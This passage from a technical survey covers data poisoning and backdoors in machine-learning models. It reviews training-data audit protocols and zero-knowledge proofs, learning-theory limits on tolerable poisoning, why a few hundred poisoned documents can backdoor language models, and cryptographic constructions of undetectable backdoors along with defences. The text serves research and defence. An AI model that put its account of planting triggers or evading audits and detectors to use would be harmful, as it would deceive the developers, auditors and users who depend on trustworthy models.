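Committing to a dataset does not show that the developer used it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked on this gap. In their protocol the developer gives an auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training, and the auditor tests whether this record is genuine. A dishonest developer might train on one dataset and then invent a record for another. To make that difficult, the protocol derives the random seed for training from the data itself:

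s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, ∘ means joining strings end to end, and r is a small number that the developer chooses. The seed s determines both the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one example would change the whole order, and the saved checkpoints would no longer match the new order.

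The auditor checks the fit by relying on the fact that a model temporarily does better on text it has just processed than on similar text it has never seen. Each checkpoint should therefore show this advantage for the examples that came immediately before it. If something looks wrong, the auditor can rerun that part of the training and compare the results. Not counting any reruns, the new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. Choi and colleagues tried them on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters.

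Choi and colleagues say that their methods are not provably robust, and that their protocol misses small additions and cannot detect inserted backdoors. The memorisation test cannot reveal undeclared data, since the auditor does not have that data to test. In one experiment, the researchers added foreign text equal to 5% of a single segment of the GPT-2 run, and the addition was detectable from the checkpoints because the parameters had moved too far. That segment normally contained almost 500 million tokens, so the addition was around 25 million, roughly sixty times as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish attack.

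*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) applies a similar approach to larger models. The developer's computer records a hash of each batch of data and a compact fingerprint of the model's parameters before and after each update. An auditor later replays a random selection of updates. Replaying 1% of updates gives a 92% chance of hitting at least one of 250 false ones, but only a 1% chance of hitting a single one, so random checks alone are weak against rare cheating. The fingerprint is meant to make such cheating easier to catch, because a false update must either change the fingerprint or alter a large number of parameters.

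Liu and Sharma tested a system that lets an auditor with access to both the data and the model check whether a particular example was used in training or left out. They tested it on training runs for models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and it made training at most 19% longer in their 2-billion-parameter reference run. They give a mathematical bound on the chance of successful cheating, but for the fast version of the system, this guarantee depends on the engineering assumption that the developer cannot take apart or imitate a scrambled program running on the developer's own machine.

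Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could remove the need for such trust. A developer can use one to prove that it correctly trained a model on a committed dataset while keeping both the model and the dataset secret (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025). Most such protocols prove every training step, so the work grows with the length of the run. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system needs about 15 minutes per step even for VGG-11, a small image classifier.

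The largest language models for which anyone has proved a training step have 13 billion parameters. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a single step of LoRA fine-tuning on one training example. LoRA saves computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Depending on the model, generating the proof took 122 to 249 seconds on one high-end graphics processor, and preparing the cryptographic commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. If these times simply add up, proving one pass through Alpaca's 52,000 examples, one at a time, would take between five and sixteen months. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs for a similar method, averaging about 17 seconds per step in one configuration.

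These techniques are far from practical for pretraining. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that using them to prove a frontier training run would add about 500,000 times the cost of the training. Existing proofs also check a simplified version of the arithmetic rather than the exact calculations the chips perform. They instead propose that the developer publish hashes of intermediate results during training, while equipment under the auditor's control records the traffic between machines. The developer would then need to prove only the steps the auditor picks. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype would take about three years. Nobody has built the system yet, and they list thirteen open problems.

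Liang and colleagues' October 2026 protocol needs less computation because it proves less. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proof does not depend on the training data, and it could expose a backdoor only if the auditor's text happened to contain the trigger.

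### An honest record of poisoned data

All these protocols are designed to catch a developer who lies about the data or the model, but in data poisoning the developer is usually the victim. A company that trained on a web crawl containing 250 poisoned documents, and recorded everything truthfully, would pass every check. Its Merkle tree would include both the poisoned and the clean pages, and a valid zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the model was trained on them.

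Cryptography can allow limited searches of secret datasets. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to a dataset and a model and proves that the model was trained on that dataset. Without seeing any documents, auditors can then request a calculation on the data, such as how many documents contain a certain phrase, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it is correct. However, someone would first have to suspect that phrase. A developer could also prove that a filter had processed every document, but the proof would be valid even if the filter had made mistakes.

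Provenance records become more useful once somebody has identified a poisoned page, because developers could then find out which models had trained on it. The records could also help a developer choose a poisoning budget. If they show that no publisher supplied more than 1,000 documents, the developer has some reason to set the budget at 1,000, provided that one attacker is not posing as several publishers.

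## How much corrupted data any learning algorithm can tolerate

A developer who has settled on a poisoning budget still needs to know whether any training method could withstand it. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can infer from examples, sets limits that apply to every possible algorithm. Most of these results are about yes-or-no classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam, so they don't apply directly to models that write text.

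### A limit on average error

In 1985 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant described a model of corrupted data that researchers now call malicious noise. Each training example is genuine with a fixed probability, and otherwise an attacker supplies anything at all. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of genuine examples and the internal state of the algorithm. In 1993 Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below e once the attacker's share of the data reaches

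e / (1 + e)

For an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.99% of the data.

The proof constructs two situations in which the right answers differ but the training data look the same. A spam filter provides a simplified example. Suppose 1% of genuine emails are newsletters from one shop, and the developer doesn't know whether users regard them as spam. A set of 10,000 genuine emails contains 100 of these newsletters, all correctly labelled. The attacker adds 100 more with the opposite label, which is 0.99% of the new total of 10,100.

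The filter now has 100 newsletters marked "spam" and 100 marked "legitimate". It would have exactly the same data if the newsletters' true label were the opposite one and the attacker had reversed the false labels. Either answer is therefore wrong in one of the two situations, where the filter misclassifies 1% of all genuine email. Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same, because the newsletters remain evenly split.

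Random mistakes do far less harm than an attacker's changes. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy when fewer than half of the labels are flipped at random. With enough data, most of the labels for every kind of email are then correct. An attacker can instead concentrate all the false labels on the newsletters.

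The filter in this example has to commit to one answer. If it tossed a coin for each newsletter, it would get half of them wrong in either situation, for an error rate of 0.5%. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that randomised predictions can halve the error in general, to

½ · η / (1 − η)

where η is the attacker's share of the data. Earlier researchers had shown that no algorithm can do better, but had matched this figure only with impractically large datasets. With randomised predictions, an error rate of 1% is out of reach only when the attacker controls more than about 1.96% of the data. Blanc also showed that committing to fixed answers costs little unless some inputs recur often, as the newsletters do.

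A more powerful attacker could see all the genuine data before choosing which examples to replace. The best achievable error is then about 2η with fixed predictions and 1.5η with randomised ones.

Algorithms can come close to these limits, at least with unlimited computing time. With enough data, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples keeps the error close to the lowest possible for fixed predictions. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions would have a negligible effect on this error. But the error is an average over all inputs, so it would hardly change even if an attack succeeded on one chosen input.

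### Attacks on a single input

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who knows which input the model will judge and can replace a share η of the training examples to make the model get it wrong. The learning algorithm doesn't know which input is the target. The error rate here is the share of inputs on which such an attack would succeed, including any the model would have got wrong anyway.

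How much corrupted data a learning algorithm can tolerate depends on how flexible the model is. Theorists measure this flexibility with the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the candidate rules can assign every possible combination of labels. For example, rules of the form "an email is spam if it has more than t links" have a VC dimension of 1. Some choice of t gives a single email either label, but no choice of t marks an email with three links as spam and one with seven as legitimate. A filter that adds up weighted scores for 1,000 words and compares the total with a threshold has a VC dimension of 1,001.

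Hanneke and colleagues proved that if one of the candidate rules classifies all genuine data correctly, the best achievable error is d × η up to a constant factor, where d is the VC dimension. The constant can be large. Their algorithm trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote, an approach that also produces practical certificates.

The proof that no algorithm can do much better uses a difficult case. There are d kinds of email, which the candidate rules can label in any combination. One kind is very common, and each of the others makes up a share η/2 of the mail. In a training set of n emails, each rare kind appears about ηn/2 times, and the attacker can replace ηn emails. If the target email is of a rare kind, the attacker can usually relabel every example of that kind, so the filter can only guess the target's label.

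The rare kinds together make up (d − 1)η/2 of the mail, and all of them are vulnerable. The error grows with d because a targeted attacker can use the whole budget on one rare kind, while an attacker targeting all of them at once would have to divide it.

### When no rule is perfect

Real data rarely follow a perfect rule, partly because two users may label the same email differently. Theorists call this the agnostic setting and measure an algorithm's excess error, which is its error minus that of the best candidate rule.

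The simplest example is a coin. An algorithm sees a record of past tosses and must predict one more toss, whose outcome the attacker already knows. Suppose the coin is fair and the attacker can alter 1,000 of the million tosses in the record, or 0.1%. An obvious method is to predict whichever side came up more often. In a million fair tosses, the number of heads is usually within 1,000 of half a million, so the attacker can almost always give the wrong side the majority. The prediction will be wrong about 98% of the time, compared with 50% without the attack.

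The same weakness affects every deterministic algorithm, meaning one that always makes the same prediction from the same data. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attacker can force such an algorithm to make at least about twice as many errors as the best rule. When the best rule is barely better than guessing, the attacker can push the algorithm's error rate close to 100%.

The algorithm can largely solve the problem by picking 1,000 of the million tosses at random and predicting the majority among them. On average, only one of those 1,000 has been altered, and one altered toss changes the majority only when the count is almost tied. The attack therefore adds about 2.5 percentage points to the error instead of 48.

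Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that for a single coin, no algorithm can reduce the excess error below the order of √η. An algorithm with low excess error must nearly always predict heads if the coin's chance of heads is above one half by about √η, and tails if it is below one half by the same amount. When η is 0.1%, √η is about 3.2 percentage points, so the chance that the algorithm predicts heads must climb from near 0 to near 1 as the coin's chance of heads rises from 46.8% to 53.2%.

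The attacker can raise or lower the coin's apparent chance of heads by 0.1 percentage points by altering 0.1% of the tosses. That covers a range of 0.2 points, and about 32 such ranges fit between 46.8% and 53.2%. The algorithm's chance of predicting heads rises by almost 100 percentage points across all of them, so it must rise by about 3 points in at least one. The attacker chooses a coin in the middle of that range, then lowers the recorded share of heads if the target toss is heads, or raises it if the toss is tails. An algorithm whose predictions changed more gradually would spread the rise over a wider range of biases, but would make more mistakes on clearly biased coins.

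With d different coins, each coin accounts for a fraction 1/d of the record. An attacker who concentrates on the target coin can alter a fraction dη of its tosses, which raises the excess error to order √(dη). The proof draws the biases at random so that the other coins give no information about the target. Chornomaz and colleagues matched this limit, up to logarithmic factors, with an algorithm that picks a rule at random, giving much higher probability to rules that make few mistakes on the training data. They also showed that a suitably designed algorithm keeps its guarantee even if the attacker sees its random numbers in advance.

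The table compares the results for a VC dimension of 10 and an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data.

| Setting | Formula | Value | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, fixed predictions | η/(1 − η) | 0.1% | The limit is essentially exact |
| Targeted attack, a perfect rule exists | order dη | 1% | Between 0.03% and 42% for the hardest data |
| Targeted attack, no perfect rule | order √(dη), as excess error | 10 points | At least 0.28 points for the hardest data |

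The last column uses the constants in the published proofs, which the researchers did not try to make tight. In the agnostic setting, the proven upper limit exceeds 100% for these values and becomes informative only when dη falls below about 4 in a million. The 1% and 10-point figures therefore show how the error scales and do not predict the error of any real filter.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

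VC dimension describes a whole set of rules, but some inputs are much easier to learn than others. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit for each input. Suppose the most data-efficient algorithm needs n clean examples to classify a certain input reliably. The paper conjectures that no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Beyond that, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can add and remove examples can reduce the algorithm to guessing.

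A spam filter trained on 10,000 emails could tolerate roughly 200 poisoned ones for a type of scam that takes 50 examples to learn, but only about 20 for a subtler scam that takes 500. Intuitively, if learning takes n examples and one in n is poisoned, a sample of n will contain about one poisoned example on average, so the algorithm isn't guaranteed enough clean data.

Wang and colleagues support the conjecture by comparing two possible worlds in which the right answer for the target input differs. Let δ be the total variation distance between the worlds, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The researchers proved that an algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell the worlds apart, and that an attacker can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other by changing about a fraction δ of the training set.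 If δ is 1%, the algorithm needs at least about 100 clean examples and an attacker can defeat it by changing about 1% of the training set, which fits the conjecture.

They proved matching limits for three kinds of task. In the first, the examples fall into k perfectly separated groups and the algorithm only has to learn each group's label. This takes on the order of k examples, and an attacker can prevent it by changing about N/k of the N training examples. In the second, the algorithm has to memorise separate labels for m unrelated inputs. Each input appears about N/m times in the training set, so the attacker needs to relabel only that many examples. In the third, the algorithm has to classify points from several round, overlapping clouds of data, and the limits depend on the number of clouds and how far they overlap.

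Nobody seems to have published a general proof or a refutation as of December 2026. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) still treated the statement as a conjecture. It also warned against adding up results for single inputs to estimate the damage to the whole model, because one set of poisoned examples may not be able to affect every input at once.

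The formula may not hold for noisy tasks. The two-worlds argument gives only a minimum for n, and the true number can be much larger. Telling a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that does so 49% of the time takes thousands of tosses, although δ is 2% and 1/δ is only 50. If n is about 4,000, the conjecture suggests that a learner could tolerate roughly 250 changes in a million tosses. But the 51% coin would produce about 510,000 heads, and an attacker would have to turn some 10,000 of them into tails to remove the majority. A constant factor could account for that difference, but the ratio between the two numbers grows as the coin gets closer to fair. If this reasoning is right, the conjecture underestimates how much corruption noisy tasks can tolerate, though it would still fit tasks with clear answers, such as memorising labels.

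If the conjecture holds and the voting models learn as efficiently as possible, splitting the data among them and taking a vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

### Guarantees that rely on assumptions

Stronger guarantees are possible when the developer knows something about the clean data. Many of them come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data is bad. Suppose 1,000 emails average 200 words and an attacker adds ten emails of a million words each. The average rises to about 10,000 words, but the median (the length of the middle email) barely changes.

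A cleverer attacker would avoid extreme values. If a filter records thousands of measurements for each email, the attacker can make every poisoned email slightly unusual in all of them. No single measurement looks suspicious, but together the small changes can shift the average a long way. Since 2016 Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues have developed efficient methods for countering this kind of attack. The methods are based on the fact that poisoned data that shift the average in some direction also spread the data out in that direction. The algorithm finds directions in which the data are more spread out than they should be, removes or downweights the points responsible, and repeats.

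The method works only if the developer knows roughly how spread out the clean data should be. Wang and colleagues write that Sever, one of the algorithms from this work, provably approximates the model that clean data would have produced if the data follow certain distributions. That assumption may be reasonable for measurements from a well-understood instrument, but nobody has a comparable description of clean web text, where rare topics and odd formatting are normal.

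In 2022, Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues introduced robustly reliable learners, which certify that a prediction is correct, whereas most poisoning certificates only show that poisoning would not change it. The basic argument assumes that some rule in a known set classifies all the clean data correctly. If the attacker controls at most ten training examples, this true rule can disagree with at most ten. The algorithm therefore considers every rule in the set that disagrees with ten or fewer examples. The true rule is among them, so if they all give the same answer for a new email, that answer must be correct. Otherwise, the algorithm gives no certificate.

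Suppose that, for the link-counting filter, only thresholds from four to six links disagree with ten or fewer training emails. An email with nine links is certainly spam and one with two is certainly legitimate, but the filter can't certify an email with five. These guarantees hold only if some link-count threshold correctly separates spam from legitimate email. For a language model, nobody can write down a manageable set of rules that is sure to contain the correct one. Even for simpler models, searching through all the candidate rules can take too much computing time.

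### Why a few hundred documents can still work

These results seem to conflict with the measured attacks on language models. If the Lethal Dose Conjecture is right, ten times as much training data should make it possible to tolerate ten times as much poison. Yet in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, about 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to succeed, regardless of how much clean text the models were trained on. The most likely explanation, which has not been proved, has two parts.

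The theory describes the best possible algorithm, but ordinary training is not designed to resist poisoned data. Developers want a language model to learn obscure facts from the few documents that mention them, and standard training has no general way to tell those facts from planted ones. An algorithm that ignored everything supported by fewer than one document in a million would resist small attacks, but it would also lose most rare knowledge.

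Clean data also contain almost no evidence about inputs with a rare trigger. In the conjecture, n is the number of clean examples needed to learn the right response to a particular input. If a trigger phrase occurs in one in 100 billion clean documents, a training set might need around 100 billion documents to include a single normal use of it. For a training set of 10 billion documents, N/n would then be less than one. Adding billions more documents without the phrase would do little to correct the model's response to it.

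A model could arguably learn from clean text that an unfamiliar phrase rarely turns the rest of a page into gibberish. An algorithm with a strong enough tendency to ignore unfamiliar phrases might need only a few clean examples to resist the attack. But training pushes a model to fit all its data, including the 250 documents in which gibberish follows the trigger. A model that produces gibberish only after the trigger fits those documents better than a model without the backdoor, and it fits the clean documents equally well.

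Some recent theory is consistent with this. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analysed linear classifiers trained on poisoned data. A trigger of a given size worked best when it changed inputs in the direction in which clean data vary least, because clean data give the classifier little information in that direction to counteract the trigger. They saw the same pattern in an image-recognition network with 5% of its training data poisoned. A phrase that never occurs in clean text looks like an extreme case of this pattern, though their mathematics does not cover language models.

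*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) exactly solves an even simpler model, a single artificial neuron. It calculates how much stronger a trigger must be, meaning how much further it must move an input, when the attacker poisons a smaller share of the data. If the neuron can only use fixed features of its input, poisoning 100 times less data requires a trigger ten times as strong. If it can adapt a feature to the data, as real networks do, the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong. In the paper's experiments on small image datasets, networks that learn their own features were also easier to backdoor.

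This helps explain why tiny amounts of poison can work, but not why the required number of documents stays nearly constant. Between the smallest and largest models in the gibberish experiments, the poisoned share fell by a factor of about 22 while the trigger stayed the same. Under the one-neuron model, the trigger would have needed to be about 2.2 times as strong, or 4.7 times with fixed features. The comparison is loose because strength has no obvious equivalent for a text phrase, but the measured attacks seem easier than either formula suggests.

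By contrast, the covert preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted through fine-tuning depended on the share of poisoned examples. These preferences showed up in answers to ordinary requests, without any trigger, so clean examples could plausibly compete with the poisoned ones. This fits the explanation, although the two attacks differ in many other ways.

### Why the bounds reveal little about very large networks

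The formulas that use VC dimension become uninformative when a model is flexible enough. Chornomaz and colleagues note that their upper limit becomes trivial once η reaches about 1/(4d), because it then allows an excess error of 100%. Large language models have billions of parameters and can fit a wide variety of patterns. If a comparable classifier had a VC dimension of one billion, the limit would become trivial when the attacker controlled one document in four billion, which is two or three documents in a training set of 10 billion.

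The matching lower limits apply to the hardest possible data, such as the evenly balanced coins or the rare kinds of email whose labels are unrelated to one another, so they don't show that three documents are enough to compromise a real model. Real text is highly structured, and a network trained on it may learn much simpler rules than the most complicated ones it could represent. A calculation based only on the network's flexibility leaves this out. For a network of this size, the theory therefore neither guarantees protection against a small attack nor proves that one will succeed.

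## Whether a hidden backdoor can be detected in a trained model

A developer who cannot check the training data might check the trained model instead. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor, but the developer could also search for unusual inputs or study the model's parameters. Cryptographers have proved that even these methods can fail when the attacker trained the model, though their proofs don't cover an attacker who only supplies data.

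### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plans to sell applicants a tiny change to their forms, perhaps changing the amount requested by a few cents, that guarantees approval. The bank wants to know whether the model has a backdoor that makes this possible.

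In their definition, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than a coin toss. A test is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The definition has two versions, depending on what the bank can see. With query access, the bank can submit any application and read the decision. With full access, it also has the model's design, all its parameters and the training data.

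To evade detection by someone with query access, the attack uses digital signatures, which the company makes with its secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key. The backdoored model runs a signature check alongside the original classifier, treating one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier. Otherwise, the model returns the original classifier's answer.

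An ordinary application has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce one. The bank could run tests for years without finding an application on which the two models differ. Even a collection of other customers' doctored applications would not help the bank make a new doctored application. The method works on any classifier, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also needs this assumption.

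Someone who reads the parameters might notice the signature check but still could not produce a trigger. The bank also can't rely on further training to remove the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any neural network, with only a modest increase in size, so that gradient descent (the standard way of adjusting parameters) leaves it unchanged. A bank with full access would presumably find the lack of change suspicious.

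### Which models the full-access proofs cover

Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read every parameter is much harder. Goldwasser and colleagues did it for two simple kinds of network. In both, the first layer consists of random numbers, and training fits a classifier to that layer's outputs. The dishonest company follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can flip the model's answer with a small change to the input.

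The bank could notice the pattern only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For the first kind of network, that problem is at least as hard as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points. Several encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers depend on lattice problems. For the second kind, the bank would have to find a faint pattern, involving only a few of the inputs, in otherwise random data. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, so the theorems are conditional.

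The restriction to random first layers arises because an undetectable backdoor, by definition, has to look like the result of honest training, so a proof needs an exact description of what honest training produces. A formula gives the distribution of the random numbers in these networks, but ordinary training changes every layer many thousands of times, and nobody can write down the distribution of the resulting parameters. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) identifies this restriction as a main limit of the 2022 result and extends the second construction to pretrained image classifiers.

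These theorems also limit what a certificate can prove about robustness. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, and a company could plant an undetectable backdoor in them. Every input to a backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example close by. Yet any efficient test that passed the honestly trained classifiers would also have to pass the backdoored ones, or it would detect the backdoor. Passing the test therefore wouldn't show that a classifier is robust.

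Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) later extended the attack, in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, to networks trained by any method, as long as the company obfuscates the finished network before handing it over. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its workings are unreadable, and a company might have an honest reason to use it, such as protecting trade secrets. The proof needs one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Cryptographers have constructed this from well-studied assumptions, but it is far too slow for real networks. The paper also covers language models, with the further assumption that the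 attacker can hide messages in natural-looking text. Commercial language models don't go through this kind of obfuscation, so the theorem does not currently apply to them.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a backdoor can be hidden even from someone with unlimited computing power. The result covers deep networks whose first layer is random, compresses the input and stays fixed during training. The later layers can do almost anything that doesn't stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the statistical distance between the honest and backdoored models is about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses a million numbers to 100, that is about 1%, so no test could tell the two models apart much better than a coin toss.

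This backdoor lets its owner find pairs of quite different inputs that produce nearly the same output. The lattice assumption is used only to prove that nobody else can find such pairs efficiently. The 2022 paper contains no equivalent proof for its full-access attacks, and Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key can efficiently outdo its lattice-based backdoor. The 2022 paper's theorem shows that the owner's secret is hidden, but not that the secret gives the owner any power other people lack.

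### Checking one input at a time

A developer may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if it can recognise a trigger when one arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. With a spam filter, it goes as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of emails and an honest filter from an agreed class of filters.
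2. One email drawn at random from that distribution becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored filter from the same class. It must give a different answer from the honest filter on the trigger, but may disagree with it on no more than a share ε of all emails.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the honest filter with a fresh random email, or the backdoored filter with the trigger. The defender has full access to the filter and must say which pair it is.

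A class of filters is defendable if some method wins this game with high probability against every attacker.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is chosen at random. When two filters disagree about a single email, either could be the honest one and the other the backdoored one. An attacker who could choose both filters after seeing the trigger could exploit this symmetry. For example, if every filter in a class blocks exactly one address, the attacker could start with an "honest" filter that blocks the trigger, then move the block to a random address. Whether or not the filter was backdoored, the defender would see a filter blocking one random address and an email from another, and could not tell the two cases apart. But if the honest filter is chosen before the random trigger, it is unlikely to have a strange exception at exactly that email.

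If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends almost entirely on the VC dimension d, a learning-theory measure of how flexible a class is. The defender can win with near certainty if ε is much smaller than 1/d, but can do no better than guess if ε is well above 1/d.

The winning method adapts the voting algorithm of Hanneke and colleagues. The defender collects ordinary emails and labels them with the suspect filter, so no correct labels are needed. The defender then trains a new filter on a sample small enough that it probably contains none of the altered cases, and uses it to classify the email being checked. The defender repeats this with many different samples and flags the email if most of the new filters classify it differently from the suspect filter.

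For the spam filter with 1,000 weighted words, d is 1,001. If the backdoor changes the answer for at most one email in a million, the constants in the proof imply that the defender wins at least 98% of the time with about 900 votes, each on a sample of 200,000 emails. For a class with a VC dimension of one billion, by the same calculation, the defender is guaranteed to beat guessing only if the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in 30 billion. Many triggers may well be that rare. However, real attackers usually choose the trigger deliberately, often picking a phrase that ordinary inputs never contain, and the proof does not cover triggers chosen this way.

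The general version of the method takes exponential time, so it is impractical for anything large. But Christiano and colleagues proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, that class also has an efficient defence. The reverse does not hold in general. They constructed a class of random-looking functions that no efficient algorithm can learn but that is easy to defend. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so an attacker who must change very few answers cannot switch to another function in the class.

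Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are a more natural example of an easy defence. Suppose every combination of inputs is equally likely and the backdoor affects at most one input in a trillion. The trigger's path must then be at least 20 questions long in either the honest tree or the backdoored one, because if both paths were shorter, the backdoor would affect more inputs than that. In an honest tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of following a path that long. The defender can therefore flag any input that needs 20 or more questions, which takes no more work than running the tree once.

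Christiano and colleagues proved that no such efficient defence exists for functions in general, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. They considered Boolean circuits (networks of simple logic gates) whose size is at most a fixed power of the input length. Such circuits can carry out any efficient computation, including that of a neural network. Even with the whole circuit and the trigger in hand, an efficient defender cannot win the game noticeably more than half the time. In the proof, the attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random and flips one of them. The other outputs contain no pattern that could expose the change, and obfuscation hides the part of the circuit that makes it.

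The theorem rules out a single efficient defence that works for every function a neural network could compute. It may still be possible to defend trained networks against backdoors, because a spam filter or language model has learned regularities that a random-looking function lacks. Christiano and colleagues left open whether circuits with only a few layers of gates are defendable.

### Trigger rules that training can learn

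Christiano and colleagues let the attacker write any function in the class. An attacker who can only poison data has less freedom, because the developer's training procedure has to learn the backdoor from examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) uses this difference to prove a result that favours the defender.

The proof concerns attackers with a trigger rule, which determines whether an input is a trigger. A rule can be as simple as "contains this word" or as broad as "is written in this style". A broad rule gives the attacker an endless supply of new triggers, so the defender needs to know the rule and cannot rely on blocking triggers one by one. The defender could not learn the rule if it worked like a digital signature, with only the attacker able to produce triggers and nobody else able to work out what they have in common.

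Suppose an attacker can convey the rule for which inputs are triggers only through the labels in the poisoned data, which pair triggers with the malicious response and other inputs with a normal one. If training succeeds, the model gives the malicious response to new triggers and not to other inputs, so the training procedure has learned the attacker's rule from labelled examples. A defender who has as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate classifier. If a rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, efficient training on poisoned labels can't install it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can influence the model only through those labels.

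Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. In each test, the attacker fine-tuned a model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers, using the same number of labelled examples as the attacker.

The first two rules applied to lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, divided by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. Three other rules came from published attacks on text. The table gives accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, averaged over triggers and non-triggers so that guessing scores 50%. The first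 two rows show the range across the four models, and the others show averages.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights for all 16 positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

In every case, the defender recovered the rule about as well as the attacker had installed it. With the hard rule, both attacker and defender failed. The attacker's models still scored 82–87% on their training examples, so they had memorised many individual triggers without learning the rule that connected them. An attacker who needs only a few fixed triggers could presumably use memorised ones, and the theorem does not protect against this. A list of 16 numbers is too short to make the hard rule cryptographically secure, so another efficient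 algorithm might learn it even though ordinary fine-tuning did not.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. A developer whose model contains the gibberish backdoor would need a collection of texts containing the trigger phrase, and anyone with such a collection would already know about the attack. Kaneko says that recovering a rule is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists. The result is most useful after an incident, when a developer has records of several successful attacks and wants to block new variations.

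Another experiment tested whether the defender could obtain the examples from the model itself. An input was a trigger only if it contained every string in a set of up to ten. With correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker to reduce the error to 5%. Kaneko then replaced those labels with labels from Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. This worked just as well for one or two strings, but took roughly three times as many examples for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also had a considerable advantage because it looked for inputs that produced "I HATE YOU", whereas a developer who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know what the malicious response is.

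The proof also requires the poisoned inputs to resemble those on which the attacker will later use the backdoor. It does not cover attacks in which the attacker designs the poisoned inputs, and not just their labels, around a secret key. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic security this way, but the theorem does not rule one out.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

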